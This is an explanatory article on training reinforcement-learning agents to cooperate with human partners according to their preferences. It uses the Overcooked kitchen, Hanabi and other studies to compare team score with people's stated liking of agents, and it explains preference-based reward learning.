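# Training reinforcement-learning agents to work with people according to their preferences

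## How agents learn to work with people

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to make the actions that earned more reward more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, the program is a neural network. The method became famous through games such as Go and StarCraft, where the person is an opponent. Working with a person is a different problem, because people vary in skill and habit and often care about more than the score. Someone cooking with a robot, for example, may want to season the food themselves as well as get dinner made. Research on human-AI cooperation looks for ways to train an agent (the AI system that acts in the shared environment) to work well with a human partner and respect what that person wants.

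### States, actions and returns

The usual formal description is the Markov decision process, which Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, lay out as follows. At each time step the environment is in some state. The agent takes an action, the state and the action together set the odds for the next state, and a reward function returns a number. The agent's policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. Learning aims for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode with later rewards counting for less:

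G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return.

When an agent shares its environment with a partner, the next state and the reward depend on both their actions. The expected return therefore belongs to a pair of policies, J(agent, partner), and no policy is best in general. The policy that earns the highest return with a given partner is called the best response to that partner. When the partner is a person, nobody can write down their policy, and training takes too many steps for them to take part. In *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025), training in a small simulated kitchen took 500 million steps. Training therefore needs a substitute for the person, and much of the research is about what that substitute should be.

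Researchers disagree less about the learning algorithm. Most of the kitchen experiments use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and keeps each change to the network small.

### A kitchen with two cooks

The standard test bed is Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* and designed it to make coordination hard. Two cooks share a cramped grid of floor tiles and counters. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and carry it to the serving area. Each cook can step in four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever is in front of it. Every delivery earns both cooks the same reward, 20 points in the original and 1 point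 in McDonald and Gonzalez's version. Agents acting at random almost never deliver a soup, so Carroll and colleagues also gave small rewards early in training for steps such as placing an onion, and later phased them out.

Now suppose one cook is a person who likes to deliver the dishes herself. In an example with invented numbers, the agent fills the pots while she plates and delivers, and the pair serves eight dishes. If they swap roles, they still serve eight dishes at the same times. At one point per dish, the two episodes have the same return, discounted or not. But if each dish she delivers is worth an extra half point to her, the episode in which she delivers is worth 12 to her and the other is worth 8. The task reward doesn't include her preference, so an agent trained only on that reward will settle on one division of the work or the other more or less by accident.

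There is some evidence that people do have this preference. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) had people play 20 rounds of the kitchen game with the same agent. Among the 23 participants whose data they kept, people gradually took over a larger share of the deliveries and left more of the onion-carrying to the agent. The team's score stayed flat, so the score alone would not have shown this change. However, the study was a software demonstration in one kitchen, with no condition designed to isolate the preference. Participants also earned a bonus of three cents per dish delivered, so anyone who thought only their own deliveries counted had another reason to make them.

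### Why practice against oneself goes wrong

The easiest substitute for a human partner is a copy of the agent. In self-play, one network controls both cooks and learns from both positions. This needs no human data and runs as fast as the simulator allows.

Self-play works well in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, and Carroll and colleagues explain why with two small game trees. In the competitive tree, the agent picks the branch where a perfect opponent would hold it to 3 points, and gets 7 when the human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative tree, the agent picks the branch where a perfect partner would help it get 8 points, but the human partner makes a mistake and both get 1. Unlike an opponent's mistakes, which help the agent, a partner's mistakes reduce the return they share, especially when the agent's plan doesn't allow for them.

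Besides making mistakes, a partner can be competent and still do things differently. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) points out that cooperative tasks usually have many conventions that work equally well but are incompatible with each other. Two copies of an agent that always move clockwise around the counter never bump into each other, so neither practises with a cook who comes the other way. Self-play maximises J(π, π), but what matters in use is J(π, person). Which convention a training run settles on is largely arbitrary. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared separately trained self-play agents in the same situation, standing below a pot with an onion in hand. Some mostly stepped left, while others mostly moved up to the pot or used it.

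An agent whose convention is to deliver soup is a bad partner for a person who likes to deliver it. Teiletche and colleagues tested an agent whose training partners had all come from self-play, pairing it with four scripted cooks it had not trained with. On average, the agent put no onions in the pot and spent its effort on scooping and serving soup. With its worst partner, the team scored zero. A real person would probably notice the empty pot and fill it, which would raise the score, but she would have to give up the delivering she wanted to do.

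### The 2019 experiment

Carroll and colleagues ran the experiment that made this failure well known. They first recorded pairs of people playing together online, keeping about 16 games for each of five kitchens. They used half of the recordings to build a human model by behaviour cloning, training a small network with supervised learning to predict a player's next action from features such as the distance to the nearest onion. They used the other half to build a second clone, which they held back as a simulated partner for testing.

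The cloned human then became part of the environment, and PPO trained an agent to earn as much reward as possible alongside it, maximising J(π, clone). In most of the kitchens, agents that trained with a competent clone from the start never learned to cook properly and let the clone earn the reward. The researchers therefore began with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy of itself with the clone.

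They compared this agent with a plain self-play agent and with one from population-based training. In population-based training, a few agents (here three) practise with each other, and altered copies of the best replace the worst. Both of the comparison agents played excellently with copies of themselves, but when paired with the held-back clone, they struggled to match even an agent that only imitated people. The agent that had practised with a human model did clearly better, though not as well as one trained with the held-back clone itself.

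The researchers then tested the agents with 60 people, each of whom met only one kind of agent and played all five kitchens for 400 steps. The agent with the human model scored higher than both rivals in three kitchens and about level with the better of them in the other two. Over all kitchens, its advantage was statistically significant against self-play (p = .01) and population-based training (p < .01). The effect was weaker than in simulation and depends slightly on data cleaning. The researchers had removed 41 games, including many in which participants, apparently to see what would happen, mostly stood around or got in the agent's way. When the uncooperative games were included, the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = .06).

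The self-play agents' observed behavior fits the explanation that they rely on conventions. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they stuck to one direction and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the agent used only the top one and would wait there for soup while the person filled the bottom one.

The basic gap between self-play and play with people has reappeared. In 2026, McDonald and Gonzalez's self-play agent made about 7.5 dishes per round with itself and substantially fewer with people. Pairs of people improved steadily over their 20 rounds, but pairs of a person and an agent did not. The remedy of training with a clone is more open to argument. A clone is a fragile model because its errors compound. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues describe how a small error leads it into situations missing from the recordings, where it makes more errors. Carroll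 and colleagues saw little benefit in the two kitchens where their clones were poor. A single clone also blends people who play differently, and *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found in a study with 25 users that people in the same kitchen follow several conventions.

Carroll and colleagues considered whether the clone helped only because its erratic play showed the agent more kinds of situation. They doubted it, but later work has shown that variety helps a lot. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used no human recordings and instead trained against a population of self-play agents at different stages of learning, including clumsy early ones. Zhang, Liang and colleagues, also without human recordings, varied the kitchens as well as the partners. Their agent earned more than five alternatives in a test with 73 people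 in two kitchens. They also cite earlier work in which agents trained by self-play across many kitchens cooperated well with people. So the 2019 failure is best read as a failure of self-play in one fixed kitchen. Even there, people compensate for many of an agent's weaknesses. In a different task, *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming* (2026) reports that participants adapted readily and did about as well with reinforcement-learning teammates as with one built from human decision rules.

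### What a person may want

All these experiments measure success by how much soup the team delivers. Carroll's clone predicts what people do, not what they would like to do. Suppose the person who enjoys delivering keeps losing the race to the serving area and starts carrying onions instead. A clone of her play will carry onions too, without showing that she would rather deliver, and an agent that trains with the clone will become very good at working with someone who is content to carry onions.

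Some preferences concern the outcome. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes, in a kitchen where either makes a valid soup. An agent of the kind that Strouse and colleagues proposed ignored this preference and added onions to the tomatoes, which made the soup worthless. The paper attributes this to the agent's training population. Every partner in it had also learned to maximise the task reward, so the agent had never trained with a partner that preferred some ingredients to others.

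Other preferences are about who does what, such as wanting to be the one who delivers the soup, and the soup can be the same whoever does it. These preferences can also change. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) describes people who repeatedly swapped roles with an AI system mid-task on their own initiative.

An agent can learn a preference because the person states it, or it can infer the preference from what the person does. People can state a preference by choosing a setting, comparing two recordings of behaviour, giving feedback as the agent works or blocking an action. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) surveys such methods. Inference saves the person the effort of stating a preference, but the agent may mistake a habit, or settling for what is available,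 for what the person wants.

### Where a preference can enter training

There are four places to put it.

- In the reward: training pays for what the person values as well as for the task, either through a term that a designer writes or through a reward model that learns from people's judgements. In the kitchen, the agent earns one point per dish and an extra half point whenever the person is the one who delivers it.
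- In the policy's input: the network receives a description of the wanted behaviour along with the state, and practises under many such descriptions. Before the round starts, the person sets "delivering dishes" to "discourage" for the agent, a control that McDonald and Gonzalez gave their participants in 2025.
- In the agent's belief about its partner: the agent estimates from her actions what she is after and chooses its own actions accordingly, an idea that assistance games make precise. She has twice gone for a plate while the soup was still cooking, so the agent goes for onions.
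- In a constraint: training looks for the highest return among policies that stay within a limit. The agent may not pick up a finished soup unless she has left it standing for 20 steps.

The choice matters even when the preference is the same. With the invented numbers, the agent earns 12 points (8 plus 4) for eight dishes that she delivers. If it finds a faster routine in which it does all the delivering and the pair serves 13 dishes, it earns 13 points, so training on the reward will favour that routine. The constraint rules the routine out, so the pair serves five fewer dishes.

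A method can also use a preference in more than one of these places. In McDonald and Gonzalez's method, the setting for deliveries is an input to the policy and also changes the agent's reward for deliveries during training. If it didn't change the reward, the agent would earn the same whatever the setting, so the setting would have no reliable effect on its behaviour.

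## Measuring success by the team's score and the person's judgement

In the kitchen example, each dish the person delivered was worth an extra half point to her, so it was easy to work out which agent served her better. In a real project, nobody knows how many points a person's preferences are worth to her. Developers have to decide before training what counts as a good partner, and afterwards they have to test whether the agent is one. They usually use the team's score for both. The score is easy to record, but in several experiments people did not prefer the partner with whom their team scored most.

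### When the best scorer is the least popular

The starkest case is a game in *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025). A person and an agent move around a circular arena where targets worth up to 15 points drift past. The person clicks on a target to send her avatar toward it. A target disappears as soon as either player catches it, so when both chase the same one, one of them wastes the trip. The shared goal is the highest possible team score.

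The researchers wrote five agents by hand instead of training them, which let them control how the agents differed. The "Ignorant" agent plans up to three catches ahead and ignores what the person is chasing. The "Omit" agent plans the same way but leaves out any target that the person has clicked on or will pass through on her way. The other three are variants of Omit. "Divide" keeps to the half of the arena away from the person, "Delay" pauses between targets for about as long as she does, and "Bottom-Feeder" goes for the least valuable targets.

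Each of the 287 participants played with two of the five agents, in a sparse arena with at most 5 targets at a time and in a crowded one with at most 15. After a three-minute round with each agent, they rated both and had to pick one. Teams scored highest with the Ignorant agent in the sparse arena, with Omit close behind, and the two were about level at the top in the crowded one. Yet people chose Ignorant in only 20% of its pairings in the sparse arena and 23% in the crowded one, while they chose Omit in 65% and 62%. In this game, then, an agent could keep out of the person's way while barely lowering the team's score.

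The most popular agent changed with the arena. Bottom-Feeder won 67% of its pairings when targets were scarce, but only 44% when they were plentiful and collecting the low-value ones was clearly wasteful.

To explain the choices, the researchers tried to predict them from differences between the two agents. Neither the person's own score nor the agent's had a clear effect. People preferred an agent whose score was close to their own, and in the sparse arena they avoided one that took targets they were already chasing. Records of play like these predicted 62% of the choices, compared with about half for guessing. The participants' ratings predicted 84% in the sparse arena and 81% in the crowded one. Part of that gap is unsurprising, since people chose just after rating both agents on statements such as "The bot was fun to play with".

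Every participant in that study earned $5 whatever the result, so choosing a partner with a worse score did not reduce anyone's pay. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, tied pay to the score and still found only a weak link between score and preference. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which partners build five coloured piles in ascending order for up to 25 points. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and can share information only through a limited number of hints.

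Each of the 241 participants played four games with one agent and four with another, from a pool of eight agents. They earned $5 plus a dollar for each point of their average score. After each block of four games they rated the agent, and the researchers added up six of the answers, about qualities such as trust and predictability, to make a teamwork rating. The correlation between this rating and the team's score was 0.35, so the score accounts for about 12% of the variation in the ratings. Without the one agent that moved at random, the correlation fell to 0.20, and the score accounted for about 4% of the variation.

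Among the seven agents that did not move at random, the average score with unfamiliar AI partners was an even poorer guide to how they would do with people. Two agents, trained with methods called Other-Play and Any-Play, had the highest averages, at about 16 points a game. But people rated both low and scored less with them than with three agents trained by off-belief learning, a method that starts from what a hint literally reveals rather than from conventions learned with training partners.

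Obvious blunders seem to be especially damaging to people's opinion of an agent. Participants could press a button whenever a partner's move looked questionable. Of the presses made after the agent played a card, 43% were for cards that the agent's information already showed to be unplayable. The paper also estimates that discarding a card known to be playable in one percentage point more of an agent's moves is associated with a rating lower by about a quarter of the scale. This estimate extrapolates beyond the data, because none of the eight agents except the random one made this mistake in more than about 0.5% of its moves.

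An earlier paper, *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu and others, 2021), compared SmartBot, a program of hand-written rules, with an Other-Play agent. Siu and colleagues later reported that a higher score did not bring a higher rating in that experiment. Mayer and colleagues cite it as evidence that people prefer rule-based partners because they are predictable and easy to play with. The 2025 results narrow that conclusion. SmartBot and the Other-Play agent got similar ratings, while the off-belief agents, which also learned by reinforcement learning, were among the best liked.

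### Warmth, and who pays for it

In the two games described so far, the person and the agent share a score. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) uses a game in which the players' interests conflict. In Coins, two players of different colours collect coins in a small room. A player earns one point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points.

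The researchers trained four agents with deep reinforcement learning. Two learned from their own reward only, and two to balance their own reward against the other player's. The researchers then overrode about half the actions of one agent of each kind, which made it clumsy. In the first two studies, with 101 and 99 people, participants played 12 one-minute rounds. They rated the agent's warmth and competence after every round, and after every two rounds said which of the last two agents they preferred. In the third study, each of 301 people played with a single agent and then chose whether to play one more paid round with it or alone.

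In all three studies, ratings of warmth and competence predicted preferences better than the participant's own score did. In the first, the ratings accounted for about 44% of the variation in stated preferences, compared with 36% for the score. In the third, the measure of fit for the choice to play on was 0.24 for the ratings and 0.10 for the score. Most of the ratings' predictive power came from warmth. People slightly preferred agents that seemed less competent in the first two studies, and competence made no clear difference to their choice in the third.

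This is good evidence that people care how a partner treats them, but warmth in Coins was also tied to their score. Agents rated as warm usually left the person's coins alone, which saved her two points each time. This may also explain the odd result about competence. People preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the efficient selfish one, which was better at taking their coins. In a kitchen where both cooks earn the same reward, a partner would have to show warmth in another way, such as leaving the deliveries to the person who likes them.

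### Where score and liking agree

Strouse and colleagues found a similar split between score and preference in the kitchen game. They had 114 people play 20 one-minute rounds with several agents and asked after every two rounds which partner they preferred. People preferred an agent that had trained with a clone of human play to one from a population of agents that had trained together (p = 0.003), although their teams' deliveries did not differ significantly. The two agents may still have differed in productivity, but deliveries alone would have given no reason to choose between them.

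In the same experiment, the agent trained with partners at several skill levels delivered the most with people, and they preferred it to every rival. The off-belief agents in Hanabi and the Omit agent in the target game also did well on both score and preference, while the random Hanabi agent had the lowest ratings of all. People seem to want a partner who can do the job. But once the obviously incompetent partners are excluded, the score is a weak guide to which of the remaining agents people will like, as the drop from 0.35 to 0.20 in Hanabi suggests.

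### Setting the standard before training

Developers should write down their definition of a good partner before they train an agent. Training tends to raise whatever measure they reward, and if they pick the measure after seeing the results, they can nearly always find one that makes the agent look good.

For the cook who likes to deliver, success could be defined by how many dishes the team serves, how many of them she delivers, and which agent she would rather play with. With invented numbers, an agent might pass if people choose it over a self-play agent significantly more than half the time, if people who say they want to deliver make at least three quarters of the deliveries, and if the team serves at most one dish fewer per round. The limit on lost dishes has to be set in advance. A small study will often find "no significant difference" in score even when there is a real loss, so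 the range of plausible differences has to exclude a loss of more than one dish.

Combining the measures into a single number depends on how many dishes a given amount of liking is worth, which nobody knows. Reporting them separately makes the trade-off visible. In Mayer and colleagues' sparse arena, the Ignorant agent had the best team score, and people chose Bottom-Feeder most often. Omit was second on both measures, and no other agent beat it on both. Which of the three to use depends on how many points one would give up for a partner people like.

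Developers may also be tempted to train agents directly on whatever predicts people's ratings. Siu and colleagues hope that measures such as how rarely an agent blunders could help to shape a training reward. But these measures' correlations with people's ratings are mostly between 0.2 and 0.5, so an agent could improve on a measure without pleasing anyone. McKee and colleagues raise the same worry about training on people's preferences, since a measure tends to become less useful once it is a target. If developers train on such a measure, they should use a different one for the final test.

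### Simulated partners first

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so it makes sense to weed out bad agents in simulation. The simulated partners must be ones the agent has not trained with, and preferably ones that come from a different method, or the test will mostly repeat the training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, offer a set of tools for this. (ZSC stands for zero-shot coordination, which means working with a new partner without further training.)

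Their method begins by giving each simulated partner a taste of its own. The partner's reward is

r_w = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where r is the ordinary task reward, each φ records whether some event has happened, such as picking up a plate, and each w sets how much this partner likes or dislikes that event. A weight of 0.5 on "delivers a dish" gives the cook from the earlier example. Limits on the weights rule out very strange partners, and keeping r in the sum discourages sabotage.

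PPO then trains the partner together with an approximate best response, which receives only the task reward. From many such pairs, the method picks a set of partners whose best responses differ as much as possible. Testing with two partners adds little if both call for the same behaviour from the agent, even if they look different. The final set also includes half-trained versions of the chosen partners, to cover lower levels of skill.

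For each partner, the agent's result is a ratio:

J(agent, partner) / J(best response, partner)

Suppose an agent serves 6 dishes with a skilled partner, where the best response would serve 10, and 3 with a clumsy partner, where the best response would also serve 3. The ratios of its score to the best possible score are 0.6 and 1. The average of 4.5 dishes would hide the agent's shortfall with the skilled partner. Wang and colleagues found that current methods score lower on this ratio with expert partners than with moderate ones.

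They also checked the simulated results against tests with people, by ranking five training methods in two kitchens. The rank correlation with the human results was 0.90 in one kitchen and 1.00 in the other, compared with 0.90 and 0.60 for a clone of human play, and 0.70 and 0.10 for a set of self-play partners. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because with five methods, swapping two adjacent methods lowers a perfect correlation to 0.90, and every kind of test ranked self-play last. The choice of kitchen also matters. Two of the commonly used kitchens barely separated the methods, and differences grew when the cooks had to share more space or choose among several recipes.

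The ratio doesn't measure whether the agent respects its partner's preferences, because its numerator and denominator both count the task reward r, not the partner's own reward r_w. An agent that takes every finished soup from a partner who likes delivering can still earn a ratio near 1 if the soups go out on time. Reporting the partner's own return next to the ratio would fix this, and is easy because the simulator already has r_w.

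Even with that repair, success in simulation may not carry over to people. The designers have to list the events a partner might care about, and Wang and colleagues concede that such a list can't be complete. People also change during a game, and Siu and colleagues point out that models of human play probably miss what happens when a person loses trust in her partner and puts in less effort or changes her strategy. In their data, an agent's average score with unfamiliar AI partners had almost no correlation with people's ratings once they left out the random agent (0.05, not significant). Carroll and colleagues' agent also had a smaller advantage with people than with the held-back clone. Simulation is therefore more useful for rejecting agents than for proving that people will want to work with the rest.

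### Then people

The studies above suggest a workable design. Each participant plays with the new agent and at least one comparison agent, rates each agent right after its round, and then has to choose between them. The participant should not know which agent is which, and the order should be random.

Random order matters because people improve with practice, so whichever agent comes second tends to look better. Hiding the agents' identities keeps people from judging an agent by its description rather than by how it behaves as a partner. Siu and colleagues told participants only that they were playing with the "first bot" or the "second bot". Mayer and colleagues gave each agent a new colour in the second arena so that people would judge it afresh.

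Participants should rate each agent soon after working with it, before they forget it. At the end of McKee and colleagues' first two studies, participants could recall only 82% and 77% of the agents well enough to describe them, compared with 94% in the study where each person met one agent. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) provides rating scales for perceived cooperation and teaming, validated with 409 participants across three studies. In one of them, 94 people played two rounds of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a reinforcement-learning agent. It helps to include a human partner for comparison, because the better of two agents may still be unpleasant to work with.

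No single measure is enough, and each misses something different:

- The team's score leaves out who did what. It can also flatter the agent, because a person who fills the empty pot or steps out of the way raises it.
- Counts of behaviour, such as deliveries, collisions or targets taken from the person, record how the work was divided but not whether she minded.
- A rating picks up her impression, but people use scales differently and may give the answer they think the researcher wants.
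- A forced choice removes the comfortable middle answer. It gives only an order, though: a faint preference counts as much as a strong one, and she can prefer the better of two bad partners.
- The choice to play on or play alone has real consequences, which makes it harder to answer politely. It mixes liking for the agent with hopes of a bigger bonus.

Studies that last three minutes or a few games also can't show whether an agent becomes tiresome after a month, or whether people learn to work around it.

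### How many people

Suppose each participant plays with agents A and B and picks one. If people in general have no preference, about half will pick A. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true split of 60 to 40, at the two-sided 5% level, a study needs

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

independent choices. The 1.96 holds the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 provides the 80% chance of detection. With 194 choices, one agent needs at least 111 of them to count as the favourite. The number depends heavily on the size of the preference:

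| True split | Independent choices needed |
|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 783 |
| 60 to 40 | 194 |
| 70 to 30 | 47 |
| 80 to 20 | 20 |

Independence matters here because a person's second choice will often be similar to their first. If 97 people each choose twice, there are 194 choices, but they are not all independent. If the correlation between a person's two choices were 0.5 (an invented figure), the study would need half as many choices again, or 291, from about 146 people.

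None of the studies above has 194 independent choices between one pair of agents. Mayer and colleagues' 287 participants were spread over ten possible pairs, or about 29 choices per pair in each arena. That is enough to detect a split of roughly 75 to 25. Siu and colleagues' 241 participants covered 28 pairs, or about nine people per pair. In McKee and colleagues' first study, all 101 people compared every pair once. Their third study had 301 choices, but each was between playing with an agent and playing alone, with about 75 people for each agent. Strouse and colleagues collected ten answers from each of 114 people and accounted for these repeated answers in their analysis.

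The studies were still large enough for what they did. Most of them pooled results over many pairs or used graded answers, which carry more information than a bare choice, and some of the preferences were very strong. The Ignorant agent's 20% comes from about 115 choices, far more than are needed to detect such a lopsided split. But in the same arena, Bottom-Feeder beat Omit by 56% to 44% with only about 29 people choosing between them, so that result could easily have gone the other way. Samples of this size can identify an agent that people dislike, but choosing between two agents that people like takes several hundred participants.

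## Learning a reward from a partner's comparisons

In the tests described so far, people choose between finished agents. Such choices can also be used to train an agent. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person compares short clips of behaviour, a reward model learns from her choices to predict how much she would value other behaviour, and a policy trains on those predictions. She never has to say how many points a delivery is worth to her. Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the method its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where the person only watched and judged. When the person is the agent's partner, she also acts in the clips she judges, which makes the method considerably harder to use.

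### The training loop

For the cook who likes to deliver, the loop runs like this:

1. The agent plays with its current policy, and the program records the states and actions.
2. The program cuts two clips from the recordings and shows them to her. In one, she delivers a soup while the agent fetches onions. In the other, the agent delivers it.
3. She picks the clip she prefers, and the program stores the pair with her answer.
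4. The reward model, a neural network that assigns a number to each step of a clip, trains on all the answers so far.
5. The policy trains on the reward model's numbers.
6. The program selects new clips to ask about, and the loop starts again.

Training alternates between the policy and the reward model because a better policy reaches situations that the partner's answers don't yet cover. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this alternation as the usual practice since Christiano and colleagues' paper. In the 2023 paper's version, the judge compares each new recording with several randomly chosen older ones, which puts new and old behaviour on the same scale.

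She could instead score each clip out of ten, but then she would have to decide what a seven means and keep to that meaning for hundreds of clips. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, argue that comparisons are less demanding, need little expertise and tend to vary less than scores, because they don't require an absolute scale.

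### From choices to rewards

To learn from a choice, the reward model needs a rule that turns its numbers into a prediction of what she will choose. It first adds up its predicted rewards over the steps of each clip, which gives a return R_A for clip A and R_B for clip B. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed for paired comparisons, then gives the probability that she chooses A:

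P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)]

The prediction is a probability because people are inconsistent. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), for instance, 50 people who gave feedback during play often rated nearly identical moments very differently.

Suppose the predicted returns are 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B. Then P = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, so the model gives A a 73% chance. The cross-entropy loss measures how badly her actual answer fits that prediction:

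Loss = −[y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)]

Here y is 1 if she chooses A and 0 if she chooses B. The loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if she chooses A, and −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, if she chooses B. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all the stored answers. The gradient of the loss with respect to the difference between the two returns is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and y. That gap is 0.27 if she chooses A and 0.73 if she chooses B, so the less expected answer changes the model nearly three times as much.

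The formula uses only the difference between the returns, so returns of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. The size of the learned difference depends on how consistently she chooses. In the kitchen example, a dish she delivers was worth 1.5 points to her and a dish the agent delivers was worth 1. A difference of 0.5 predicts that she picks the clip with her own delivery 62% of the time. If she picks it nine times out of ten, training will widen the difference to ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, though she may just be good at spotting a mild preference. A developer can't tell from the learned reward how many dishes she would give up to make the delivery herself, and so still has to choose a weight when adding it to the task reward.

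Her choices constrain the order of the clips but don't determine a unique reward for each step, a limit of comparisons that Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Small errors in the step rewards can therefore go unnoticed. In an example with invented numbers, a reward model wrongly adds 0.01 for every step the agent spends beside the serving area. Over a 50-step clip, this adds at most 0.5 to the return, which raises the predicted chance that she prefers the clip from 50% to at most 62%. An error of that size is easy to miss when her answers are inconsistent. Over a 400-step round, it adds up to 4 points, as much as the reward for four dishes, and training will push the agent toward the serving area. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*,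 identify this build-up of errors over long control tasks as a weakness of fitting a reward before training on it.

### Which clips to ask about

A person will answer only so many questions, so the choice of questions matters. If the reward model correctly gives clip A a 99% chance of being preferred, her answer carries only 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with a full bit if the chance is 50%. But at 50%, she may be choosing at random because she doesn't care which clip she picks, in which case the extra information is useless.

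A common remedy is to train several reward models on the same answers, each from a different random start, and ask the partner about pairs where their predictions differ. If one model gives A a 90% chance of being preferred and another gives it 10%, her answer will be strong evidence against one of them. If both give it 50%, she may just be indifferent between the two options.

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that existing methods for choosing which clips to compare often pick clips of things the current policy no longer does. Answers about these clips may improve the reward model overall but contribute little to training the policy. For example, once the kitchen agent has stopped bumping into counters, asking the cook whether she minds it doing so is of little use. Selecting clips from the policy's recent behaviour gave significantly better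 results.

### When the judge is also a player

In the kitchen, each clip shows two cooks, one of whom is the person comparing the clips. She judges how the pair behaves, so the reward model has to score her actions as well as the agent's. Training the agent on that reward then requires either her actual policy or a model of it, to supply her action at each step. Carroll and colleagues cloned human players because they also needed a substitute for the human partner.

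A bad substitute for the human partner can spoil training even when the reward model is perfect. Suppose the model has correctly learned how much more the partner values delivering soups herself than having the agent deliver them, but a program that presses buttons at random takes her place during training. The program almost never delivers a soup, so the agent earns almost nothing by leaving soups for it. The agent learns to deliver every soup itself, and it keeps doing so when paired with a person who wanted to deliver them.

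Bhambri, Verma and colleagues describe *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming* (2023, revised 2024) as the first study of preference-based reinforcement learning in human-AI teams. They model the problem as a cooperation game in which the person and the agent receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The agent never observes the reward and has to learn it by asking the person to compare clips. A single learned reward covers both the task and the person's preferences about how the team does it.

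Two quantities describe how hard a game is. "Human flexibility" is the number of policies the person is willing to follow. "Access to the human policy" is Q/N if she supplies her real actions to the agent in Q of N training episodes. In the easiest case, which the paper calls "specified orchestration", she follows a single policy and the agent has full access to it. Her behaviour then becomes a fixed part of the environment, and the problem reduces to ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning.

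Full access to the human partner would require her to play throughout training, which is rarely practical. Instead, the agent can practise in a simulator with imagined human actions and ask her only to judge clips. She then doesn't have to play, but the agent has to model her behaviour as well as her preferences.

### What the kitchen study found

To find out whether flexibility matters to people, Bhambri and colleagues had 20 people cook and deliver soup with a helper agent in a modified version of Overcooked. In the adaptive case, participants could take any action and had to work out how to coordinate with the helper. In the fixed-plan case, they received a plan, and the screen highlighted the next suggested action in red.

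The task took participants 1 minute 33 seconds on average when they had to adapt and 46 seconds with a fixed plan. Everyone finished the task with the fixed plan. In the adaptive case, 6 people adapted by taking a bowl from a station where the helper could pass things to them, and only 2 of them finished. All 10 people who did not adapt and fetched a bowl from the dispenser finished. These groups add up to 16 of the 20 participants, and neither the main text nor the appendix accounts for the other 4. The paper also reports total session times inconsistently, with 121 seconds for the adaptive case and 76 for the fixed plan in the text, but 112 and 81 in a table.

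Participants also found adapting somewhat more tiring. They compared the mental demand of the two cases on a scale from 1 (much more when adapting) to 7 (much more with the plan), and the average for the overall task was 3.1, slightly below the midpoint of 4. Their average frustration over deciding what to do next was 2.75 out of 5 when adapting and 2.2 with the plan.

These results support the idea that adapting on the fly takes effort, but the comparison favored the plan. People following the plan could see which action to take next, and that alone should make them faster. The paper also describes the adaptive case first, and if participants played in that order, practice would have helped them with the plan. The study also did not test whether people are better off with an agent that has learned their preferences, because the helper did not learn from their comparisons.

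### What happened in training

The training experiments addressed that learning problem in simulation. In a highway task, the agent's car had to overtake the person's car and merge into its lane, using the side of the road the person preferred. In the other tasks, the person and the agent each controlled some joints of one simulated body. In the walker task, for example, the person moved the right leg and the agent the left.

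Bhambri and colleagues adapted three existing methods for training a single agent from comparisons:

- PEBBLE starts by having the agent reach as many different states as possible, so that the early clips show varied behaviour. Whenever the reward model changes, it recalculates the rewards of all the stored experience.
- RUNE builds on PEBBLE and encourages the agent to explore where the reward models are uncertain.
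- SURF also builds on PEBBLE. It gets more out of each answer by training on extra pairs that nobody has judged, where the reward model is already confident of the answer.

For the simulated bodies, the program asked for 14 comparisons after every 10,000 steps of training, up to a total of 1,400.

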